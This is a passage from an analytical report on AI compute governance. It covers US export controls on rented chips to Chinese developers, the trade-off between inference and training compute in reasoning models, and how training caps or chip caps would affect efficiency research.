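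The lag may also have stayed steady because the overall compute gap between the two countries has not changed much, rather than because Chinese efficiency gains have made up for a growing American lead in chips. Epoch AI's author guesses that this is the reason, which would fit the multiplying view well. The guess is tentative because good data exist only for training compute, where the gap has grown somewhat.

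### What Chinese developers expected in 2026

Some of the people best placed to judge the gap were pessimistic at the start of the year. Mint reports that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told a Beijing conference in January that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". Zhipu had just gone public in Hong Kong, so he had reason to sound more hopeful. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, guessed on the spot that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

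Lin's reason was that American companies devote a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to meet customer demand. That supports RAND's point about experiments. But his odds are for overtaking, and a developer can stay six months behind for years without taking the lead.

By June, Tang sounded more confident. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". A match in January 2027 would put the lag at about seven months or a little more. Hindustan Times, which reported the exchange, took his confidence seriously but said new restrictions could change the outlook.

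### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

The restrictions that followed mainly targeted remote access. The US had long controlled where its chips could go, and in May guidance the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad need a licence. But a Chinese company could still rent remote access to chips someone else owned. The rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close that gap, according to the BIS announcement.

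Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Total processing performance is the measure of chip speed that the controls use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

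DeepSeek trained V3 in about 54 days on 2,048 H800s, so training it on 750 would have taken about five months. V4-Pro would have taken more than a year. Companies can still rent enough chips for many experiments without a licence, but not enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a licence requirement, and Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* says officials will review applications case by case, so it is not a ban. The rule also covers firms that train or supply models on behalf of Chinese companies, but it exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Morrison Foerster says data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The firm also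 says BIS will take public comments until 19 January, so the limit could still change.

The first effects reached several companies within weeks:

- **Z.ai** reportedly pushed back its release calendar because it had less access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware gives this report, citing Reuters.
- **Tencent**'s president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down and that updates would come later.
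- **Alibaba**'s chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. It will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head.
- **DeepSeek** limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, and moved the chips to training, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

The rule did not cause all of this. DeepSeek's limits began in mid-November, at about the time the government published the rule and before it took effect. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that the shortage had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year. The clearest sign that the rule mattered is a Bloomberg report, cited by Tom's Hardware, of excess computing capacity in Asian data centres, which suggests that Chinese customers had left or were expected to leave.

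The effect of the restrictions depends on what a company does with AI. The founder of a Chinese education-technology firm told AFP that companies building applications had hardly noticed them, because few of these companies train their own models (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). Small laboratories have the most to lose, since Tencent and Alibaba have other income and large stocks of chips.

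### What the lag in 2027 could show

The rule is a better test than the earlier controls, under which the shortage developed so gradually that its start is hard to date. It has a clear start, affects a channel whose approximate size is known, and does not affect American developers. Engineers also have a long record of lag estimates from before the rule.

The expected change is small, however. With $g$ at 15, the formula implies that Chinese developers would fall only about 1.3 months further behind if they lost every rented chip (nearly a quarter of their compute) and efficiency did not respond at all. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree by more than that about the lag of a single model. Losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the increase to about 2.6 months.

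The loss could be larger for the leading models, which determine the lag. The Journal reports that China's top laboratories relied on Nvidia chips for their flagship models, especially in early training, and that many used data centres in places like Malaysia and Indonesia. A laboratory that lost two-thirds of its training compute would fall almost five months further behind, enough to show up in most of the estimates. American compute will also keep growing, so the lag would widen each year that the gap in access lasted.

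The strongest evidence for Brookings' side would be a lag that stays at six or seven months through late 2027, or shrinks, while Chinese compute is clearly lower than it would otherwise have been. New methods for saving compute, published after November 2026 and unknown in America, would make Brookings' case much stronger. A lag of nine months or more that is still growing at the end of 2027 would favour RAND. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of a nine-month lag if American companies also succeed in limiting distillation.

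Distillation is the main complication. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, a month before the rule, so either the defences or the rule could cause a longer lag in 2027. A steady lag would be easier to interpret, because Chinese developers would have kept pace after losing both rented chips and some of their access to American models. Stockpiles or more chips from Huawei could still explain it, though. UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

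Most models released in early 2027 will have done much of their training before the rule took effect, so only those from the second half of the year will be much use for judging its effect. If Chinese developers adapt as slowly as the cotton industry did, where patents for handling Indian cotton peaked two years after the blockade began, the lag could grow in 2027 and shrink in 2028. A rise in Huawei's output would produce the same pattern, so analysts would need to know the training compute of each new Chinese model to tell the two explanations apart.

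## Reasoning models: spending compute on answers instead of training

A developer that cannot train a bigger model can use more compute on each question it gives its existing model. Since late 2024, American and Chinese developers have done this with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Some apparent gains from better algorithms therefore come from moving compute from training to inference. A cap on chips covers the compute used for both training and inference, whereas a training cap does not cover inference.

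### How a finished model gains from more compute

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists several ways to spend extra compute on a question after training, including longer deliberation, more samples and search over partial solutions.

The simplest way to spend more compute on an answer is to let the model reason for longer. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it works from. If it answers a hard sum immediately, it has only a few passes through its layers to find the result. Writing out the steps gives it another pass for every token and lets it build on earlier results or correct a mistake. With ordinary attention, the compute needed grows faster than the length of the reasoning, which is one reason DeepSeek reduced the compute that long contexts need in V4.

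A developer can also have the model try the same problem many times. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try has a probability $p$ of 2% of solving a problem, at least one try succeeds 18% of the time with ten tries and 87% of the time with a hundred. But extra tries help only if something can pick out the right answer. Automatic tests can do that for computer programs, but a model choosing among its own essays will often choose badly, and extra tries then stop helping. They also don't help with problems the model has no chance of solving. Benchmarks contain problems of varying difficulty, so overall scores rise gradually. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites a finding by Brown and colleagues that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, which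 means that each tenfold increase in compute gives about the same improvement.

Search uses compute more selectively. The software considers possible next steps, uses the model to judge which look promising, and explores those further. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, called its neural network thousands of times in this way before choosing a move.

Agents combine all of these with tools. An agent that writes software can run its program, read the error message and keep trying for hours. The error message is information the model could not have produced by thinking longer, so agents can often use far more compute than a model that only reasons.

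### How reinforcement learning made long reasoning pay

Earlier models could also reason step by step when a user asked them to, but they had learned mostly by predicting ordinary text, which contains few long records of someone trying an approach, failing and starting again. OpenAI changed this with o1, announced in September 2024, by training it with reinforcement learning. In this method, software scores the model's attempts and adjusts its parameters to make the better ones more likely.

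Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem whose answer is known, and four of them are right. Training makes the reasoning in those four more likely and the reasoning in the other 12 less likely. Over many problems, the model picks up habits such as checking a result, because attempts that include them succeed more often. This method requires a large supply of problems with answers that software can check, but nobody has to write out example reasoning by hand.

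OpenAI published charts showing that o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition mathematics test, rose with both the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the compute spent on each question. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and published its method and parameters. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), an ordinary model of similar scale would have needed about ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model on three science and mathematics tests.

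Reinforcement learning now takes a lot of compute too. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites a report that xAI used about as much compute on it as on pre-training for Grok 4, but he sees no large improvement from this. He suspects that the method is very inefficient for the largest models. One likely reason is that an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens but give the training software only a single right-or-wrong result.

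### The exchange rate before reasoning models

Several years before o1, Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far inference can replace training. He trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The networks used search to choose moves, so Jones could vary the compute for training and for play separately. On a nine-by-nine board, using ten times more compute for training cut the search compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. Jones had thought of compute during play as much cheaper than compute during training, and was surprised that it could so easily replace training. On reflection, he thought this was because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

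Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended the Hex experiment and found that the rate at which search can replace training changes with skill. Weak players needed about 40 times more search to make up for ten times less training, while strong players needed only about 13 times more search to make up for 40 times less. Near perfect play, search and training could no longer be traded for each other.

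Villalobos and Atkinson also studied AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote many candidate programs for each coding problem. When AlphaCode could submit only ten candidates, using about 28 times more inference compute cut the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of ten, and generating more candidates beyond that didn't help. When it could test every candidate, a million times more inference compute might have cut the training compute by a factor of a thousand. The second estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, and in an easier mathematics test the gains ran out. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few valuable tasks to have answers this easy to check, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

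One estimate is that, for most language tasks, a developer could cut training compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute on each answer. Combining two quite different techniques might cut training compute by a factor of 100 or even 1,000. A 2024 study by Snell and colleagues compared repeated sampling with having a model correct its own answers, and proposed a way to divide compute between them. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* concludes that no single law covers all these methods, because the results depend on how hard the question is and how reliable the feedback is.

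Ord turned the earlier findings into a rule of thumb in a first version of his analysis, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). If $T$ is the training compute and $I$ is the compute per answer relative to an ordinary model, then

$$\log_{10}(\text{effective training compute}) = \log_{10} T + 0.7\,\log_{10} I$$

Ten times more compute per answer then has the same effect as five times more training compute, and matching ten times more training compute takes about 27 times more compute per answer.

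### Measurements from 2026

Ruiloba Portilla tested the exchange rate on public results from reasoning models. He sorted the models by estimated training compute and compared how many tokens they needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the science test. Models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, while those trained with about $10^{24}$ needed 1.6 million. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts give a factor of 14.

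Neither figure measures compute exactly. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so it uses fewer operations per token. If the larger models had three times as many active parameters, 14 times as many tokens would take only about five times as much compute. On the other hand, the models with more training compute probably tend to be newer and use better methods, which would make training compute look more valuable than it is.

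In the same data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and scores flattened or fell once a model had used enough tokens. Comparing two OpenAI models released on the same day avoids some of the problems. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an agent test that is easier by Epoch AI's measure, the smaller model gained more. This suggests inference replaces training least well on the hardest tasks, although the comparison covers only two settings for each model.

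DeepSeek's own comparison of two of its models supports this. V4-Flash took about a quarter of V4-Pro's training compute, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per training token. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash did about as well as Pro on reasoning tests when given a larger thinking budget. It still did worse on the most difficult agent tasks and on tests of knowledge, where extra reasoning can't supply facts a model never learned.

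### FrontierMath Erdős: what more money bought

OpenAI announced solutions to ten open mathematical problems in August 2026, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success or what the failures cost. Epoch AI designed a test that counts the failures. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, and the models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs.

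The test also shows how a modern agent uses compute. Each model had a command line, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and could hand parts of the work to other agents. It could work on a problem until it had a valid proof, spent $300 or used up 72 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each tried every problem once. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

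Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the agent's set-up. Astra solved three more problems, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

| Problem number | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
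| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra could spend more than its official budget of $300 per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that their software calculated Astra's spending using an older model's prices, which were about half the real ones. Failed attempts therefore cost about $560 each. Astra also solved problem 1 in the main run for $405, but they did not count that solution because it cost more than $300. So Astra solved two problems at a limit of $300 each, three at about $560, and five when total spending averaged more than $3,200 per problem. Spending about 11 times the official budget produced two and a half times as many solutions.

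These numbers are too small for a reliable curve, and Epoch AI spent some of the extra money on problems that Astra had already solved. The failures are more informative. Astra never succeeded in 172 attempts on the 56 other problems, so its average chance of success per attempt on them is probably below 2%. Repeated attempts help with problems like 548, where one try in three worked, but have so far produced no solutions for most of the list.

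A better model made more difference than a larger budget. Astra disproved problem 74 for as little as $47, while the other four models failed on it with $300. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

### When longer answers cost less than more training

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 250 GFLOP per training token. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute because it requires only the prediction step, so a 1,000-token answer takes about $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP.

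Suppose that DeepSeek wanted the improvement that ten times more training would bring. It could do the training, which would take an extra $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or it could use $k$ times more compute on every answer. The extra training becomes the cheaper choice after $n$ answers, where

$$n = \frac{9 \times 3.7 \times 10^{24}}{(k-1) \times 8 \times 10^{13}}$$

If each answer needs 100 times more compute, $n$ is about 4 billion. The table gives the result for other exchange rates. Its last column uses an example from Villalobos and Atkinson, in which 300 million users each ask for one 1,000-token answer a day.

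| Extra compute per answer that replaces 10 times more training | Where the rate comes from | Answers until training is cheaper | Time at 300 million answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Low end for most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson | 46 billion | 5 months |
| 15 times | Jones, for Hex | 30 billion | 14 weeks |
| 25 times | Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate, close to Ord's rule | 17 billion | 8 weeks |
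| 100 times | High end for most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson | 4 billion | 2 weeks |

The formula assumes that the better-trained model takes no more compute to run. That model would probably be about three times as large, which would raise the figure in the first row to about 61 billion and hardly change the one in the last.

For a mass-market chatbot, longer answers become more expensive than a new training run within months, even at the most favourable rate. They are far cheaper than a new training run for a laboratory that wants a few million excellent answers for its own research. Villalobos and Atkinson predicted this split in 2023. They expected companies to sell versions that are cheap to run and reserve more capable, more expensive versions for a few customers or their own use.

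### What a training cap would leave open

A training cap changes the comparison because it rules out the extra training. If the cap were set at V3's $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, developers could still match a model trained with ten times as much compute by using 100 times as much compute per answer, at the least favourable rate in the table. At the speed V3's chips reached in training, serving 300 million users would take about 720 H800s with ordinary answers and 72,000 with the longer ones. Real services would need more, because memory often limits how fast chips can generate text.

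Ord makes the same point about copies. The chips that trained a model can run a very large number of copies once training ends. If each copy needs 100 times more compute, only 1% as many can run, so a new capability affects far fewer tasks at first. He also thinks the first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do, which would give researchers and governments time to study them before they spread. Policymakers who want a cap mainly to slow AI's effect on the economy would probably welcome the delay.

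The high price would not last, though, and a training cap would not slow its fall. Roodman estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has recently fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold premium would disappear in less than two years. At threefold a year, roughly what Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, it would take about four.

The price also does little to stop someone who needs only a few answers. Ord warns that a person who stole a model, or downloaded a free one, could use a great deal of compute on one dangerous task, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons. He also notes that governments would find inference harder to monitor than training because it does not need a single giant data centre.

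A cap might also push up the price of answers in another way. Developers now often train a smaller model on more text than would give the best result for the training compute, because it is cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models are shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would give the best result. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that 16 times more training compute can make answers about five times cheaper at equal quality. A developer already at the cap could not use that extra compute, and would have to choose between a more capable model and a cheaper one.

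### Where the returns flatten

The risk to a training cap depends mostly on how far a developer can increase the compute used per answer before it stops helping. Ord gives the example of a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more compute per answer and performs like one trained with $10^{27}$. His rule of thumb gives nearly the same gain, equivalent to $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$ orders of magnitude more training compute. But the rule is based on trade-offs between training and inference that mostly covered one or two orders of magnitude, and the Hex and coding data don't support a general gain of that size.

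Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the flattening keeps training caps useful and that the danger in Ord's example is smaller than it looks. He did the work on a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed such a cap, so his conclusion supports its position, but the flattening appears in every half-year of his data. His analysis covers only the length of a single attempt. It leaves out the method with the largest measured gains, which is to make many attempts and choose well among them.

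Ord had already become more cautious by October 2025. He wrote that gains often flatten after a few orders of magnitude and that the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute. It is still disputed whether the ceiling can keep rising while training compute stays fixed. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, on a set of visual puzzles. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown over time on three of his four tests, all except the one that tests reasoning over long documents. But newer models also tend to have more training compute, and he has too few results to compare older and newer models trained with the same amount.

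If the ceiling stays at about 100 times the ordinary compute per answer, the total gain under Ord's rule is equivalent to about 25 times the training compute. That would weaken a cap a lot, but only once, and governments could compensate by setting the cap lower. If research keeps raising the ceiling, no fixed allowance would be enough. Some proposals therefore limit inference as well as training.

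Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, such as $10^{24}$ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length. He concedes that this would make the rules more complicated and the line harder to draw. He also suggests testing what each model can do with a large inference budget. Such tests could be expensive, since Astra failed two out of three attempts on each of two Erdős problems that it solved.

### When long answers become training data

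A developer can also use answers that took a lot of compute to train the next model. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, as Ord describes. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, each using search to choose its moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so it could play better without searching, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The version of AlphaGo that beat the world champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

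Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and thinks it could speed up progress in language models considerably. If it worked, the model would keep the benefit of long reasoning without using the extra compute on every answer. He also says it may fail because the gains may run out quickly or each round may need a larger model. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have a result as clear as a win in Go. He had seen no laboratory succeed with it on language models by late 2025. Ruiloba Portilla argues that the conditions for it are now in place, mainly because running models has become much cheaper, but he has no direct evidence that any laboratory is doing it.

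Developers already use a milder form of this. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 with reinforcement learning for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained one model to imitate all of them. This saves the compute needed to run several specialized models, but the combined model still reasons at length, so it doesn't reduce the compute used for reasoning.

This makes a training cap hard to define. Suppose DeepSeek used V3 to write 100 trillion tokens of solutions and kept the best trillion as training data. Writing the solutions would take about $8.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than twice the compute of V3's original training run. Training on the kept tokens would take only $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. A cap that counted only this second step would miss 97% of the compute used to improve the model. Ord says the European Union's AI Act does count compute used for inference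 during training, although its oversight begins only when a company puts the model on the European market.

Even a rule that counts the compute used to generate training data would be hard to enforce. A developer could save the best answers its model wrote for paying customers and train on them a year later. The chips would have been doing ordinary inference when they generated those answers. To count that compute as training, inspectors would need records of where the training data came from as well as how the chips were used.

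### The same chips for training and answers

A chip-output cap avoids this problem of definition because it applies however the chips are used. Developers under the cap have to divide the same chips between training and answers, as DeepSeek did when it restricted its chatbot so that it could use more chips for training.

Ord's rule gives a rough idea of the best division. Suppose that a developer has total compute $B$, uses $T$ for training, and spends $I$ on each of $Q$ answers, so that $T + QI = B$. If capability rises with $\log T + 0.7 \log I$, the developer does best by giving answers a share of

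$$\frac{QI}{B} = \frac{0.7}{1.7} \approx 41\%$$

whatever the number of answers. If a cap then halves the developer's compute, training and compute per answer both fall by half. Together these cost as much capability as cutting training alone by a factor of $2^{1.7}$, or about 3.2. A developer that wants to serve everyone therefore loses more than the reduction in chips suggests.

Under a training cap alone, the same developer's stock of chips could keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports growth in compute capacity of 2.6 times in a year. If that continued and all the new chips went into longer answers for the same number of users, the developer would nearly double its effective compute each year ($2.6^{0.7} \approx 1.9$) until the returns flattened. In practice much of the growth would go to new users. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than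 the world's capacity to supply them, in the newsletter *Is a compute crunch coming?*

Epoch AI also found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the same year, about 1.8 times as much as compute capacity. Some of the difference probably comes from better software, which would keep improving under a cap on chip output, and some from newer chips with faster memory, which a cap might or might not limit.

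A cap on chip output also lets developers serve fewer people. A developer that turned away nine customers in ten could spend ten times as much compute on each remaining answer, or use the freed chips for its own research. The cap therefore limits the total work AI systems can do more tightly than it limits the quality of their best answers.

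## How much efficiency research could continue under a compute cap

Developers need chips for research as well as for training models and answering users. To test whether a new method saves compute, engineers usually train models with and without it and compare them. A cap makes successful experiments more valuable, because any saving lets developers do more with their allowed compute, but it also leaves less compute for experiments. If researchers need a lot of compute to find new methods, the cap would slow efficiency gains, but if they need only a little, efficiency would keep improving and the cap would weaken every year.

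### What 36 published methods cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop methods that later became standard. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, and worked out the compute behind each from the paper that introduced it. Where the papers gave enough detail, he also recorded the combined speed of the hardware. For the Transformer, he added up the operations for every model that Google's researchers trained for their 2017 paper, including versions they trained only to see what each part contributed. The total was $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and they trained all the models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips.

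Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are ways to divide a model among chips, such as ZeroBubble, from which DeepSeek took an idea for DualPipe. They give the same results as the older method, so researchers can test them in a few training steps without training a whole model. But the tests can need many chips at once. Researchers tested one of these methods on hardware with the combined speed of about 350 H100s. Meta's multi-token prediction needed the most operations of the 36, at $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a tenth of V3's main training run.

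Among the other 27 innovations, the compute used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew by a factor of about 2.1. Chip performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations could have been developed under a cap. About half would have been possible if each had been limited to the total compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible if each group of researchers had been limited to hardware as fast as eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow efficiency research dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in China.

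### Older methods make up the surviving half

His list covers a decade, and the innovations that needed little compute are mostly older. GPT-2 took roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to train. The table shows how many of the innovations in his data would have fit under a cap at that level and under three higher caps.

| Most compute allowed for one innovation's experiments | Possible, out of all 36 | Possible, out of the 8 from 2024 |
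|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about GPT-2's training | 21 | 0 |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 24 | 1 |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 29 | 3 |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 36 | 8 |

The limit that allows more than half of the innovations on the whole list allows none of those from 2024, which include DeepSeek's latent attention and its version of mixture of experts. The experiments for the median 2024 innovation used about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Barnett gives $10^{21}$ FLOP a month as an example of the allowance a regulator might set. At that rate, a group would need about ten years to run the experiments for a typical 2024 innovation.

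The compute used to make discoveries may have risen because researchers had already found the methods that show up in small experiments. It may also have risen because researchers had more chips and used them, and Barnett thinks this is at least part of the reason. If so, a group with fewer chips could have made some of the 2024 discoveries with less compute.

He projects that by 2028 the median innovation, excluding those that need negligible compute, will take about $10^{24}$ FLOP and hardware as fast as 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow efficiency research, although they are 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train leading models in 2025.

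### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate covers only published experiments, which add up to about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for all 36 innovations, or 40% of V3's main training run. Laboratories run many more experiments than they publish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training runs of its models and the other 90% for experiments. It cites similar ratios for Chinese companies. Counting failed and unpublished work would make caps look more restrictive.

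Developers also retest a method at larger scale before they rely on it, and Barnett mostly leaves these tests out. His figure for one method of training with 8-bit numbers is $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. DeepSeek's tests of 8-bit training for V3 probably took about three times as much. Moonshot's engineers found that the advantage of Muon, the optimizer they adopted, faded in larger models until they corrected Muon. Counting these tests would also make a cap look more restrictive.

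The list omits work by closed laboratories, which could change the result in either direction. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably run larger experiments than those listed, but they may do so because they have the chips, not because the research requires it. The hardware result is also weaker than the result for operations, because Barnett found no hardware speed for 13 of the 36 innovations, including all eight from 2024. His estimate for eight H100s therefore mostly describes older work.

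He left out post-training, which at the time used much less compute than pre-training. Including it would probably have added innovations that took little compute to develop and made caps look less restrictive. Including it may no longer have that effect, since xAI reportedly used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4.

Researchers would adapt to a cap, which is the strongest reason to think it would restrict research less than the estimate suggests. They could run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner, and look for methods that need little compute to test. Nobody has measured how much compute this would save. DeepSeek's record suggests that a moderate shortage doesn't force researchers to rely on tiny experiments. V3's 2,048-chip cluster could have run the published experiments for latent attention in a little over two days, at the speed its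 chips reached in training.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Barnett's count weights every innovation equally, but innovations vary greatly in value, and their value can depend on how much compute a developer has. The usual measure of value is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. An innovation is scale-independent if this gain is the same for small and large models, and scale-dependent if it grows with training compute. A cap limits how much developers can gain from scale-dependent innovations.

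*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training Transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at many sizes up to about 29 million parameters. The loss $L$ fell with training compute $C$ along these curves, where 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can go below:

$$L_{\text{Transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage keeps growing. Setting the two losses equal shows that this advantage, measured as a compute-equivalent gain, is proportional to $C^{0.39}$, since $0.093/0.067 - 1 \approx 0.39$. Giving the Transformer ten times more compute therefore makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger.

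In the experiments, the improved Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a loss that small models reach easily and 29-fold at a lower loss. Later improvements to the Transformer, such as better ways of encoding word order, saved about the same share of compute at every size tested. Multiplying the individual gains of all the changes, including the move from the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. A developer under a cap who combines many small savings should therefore expect a total gain smaller than their product.

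*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extends the curves to the compute that developers used in 2023, about 100,000 times beyond the tested range, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The estimated gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, but changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives estimates from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Careful tuning of the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. Scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across that whole range of estimates, so the conclusion that they matter most is more certain than any of the totals.

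Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested five methods on small copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps. For each method, they measured the speedup in reaching the same loss. A speedup below 1 means the method wasted compute.

| Method | What it does | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
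|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Shares one set of keys and values among all heads | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers in each layer at a steady size | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Encodes how far apart two tokens are | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Calculates attention in blocks, to move less data | 1.06 | 1.00 |
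| The last three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

They classify the first two methods in the table as compute-dependent and the others as compute-independent. A researcher with only the smaller model would probably have dropped the first two, which developers now use in much larger models. But neither beat the baseline even at 110 million parameters. The methods they call compute-independent also helped less in the larger model, when they should have helped about equally at both sizes. The larger model was not fully trained, which would have taken about 600,000 steps, so some of these differences may only reflect early training.

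Using figures from published papers, Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the Transformer improved efficiency 20- to 50-fold and mixture of experts 7- to 11-fold, but that layer normalisation and rotary embeddings improved it less than twofold. They conclude that limits on hardware would not stop efficiency gains but could greatly affect the biggest ones. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1, which differ in many ways besides the use of mixture of experts.

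An innovation can take little compute to discover even if its value depends on scale. By Barnett's figures, the Transformer took $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to develop, well within the tightest limit in the first table, and it brought most of the gains of the following decade. DeepMind's 2022 work on balancing model size and training text took $10^{23}$ FLOP, 2,600 times as much, and gave a gain of about 3.7-fold at 2023 levels of compute. A cap might therefore let developers invent something as important as the Transformer but prevent them from getting its full benefit, or from noticing how good it is.

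*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, explains why better algorithms are easier to notice with more compute. At the scale developers use today, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, but in a small test poor tuning could more easily hide the difference. Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. The figures behind this estimate differ from those in the current version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Nearly all of the progress in the fixed-compute case comes from the move to the Transformer.

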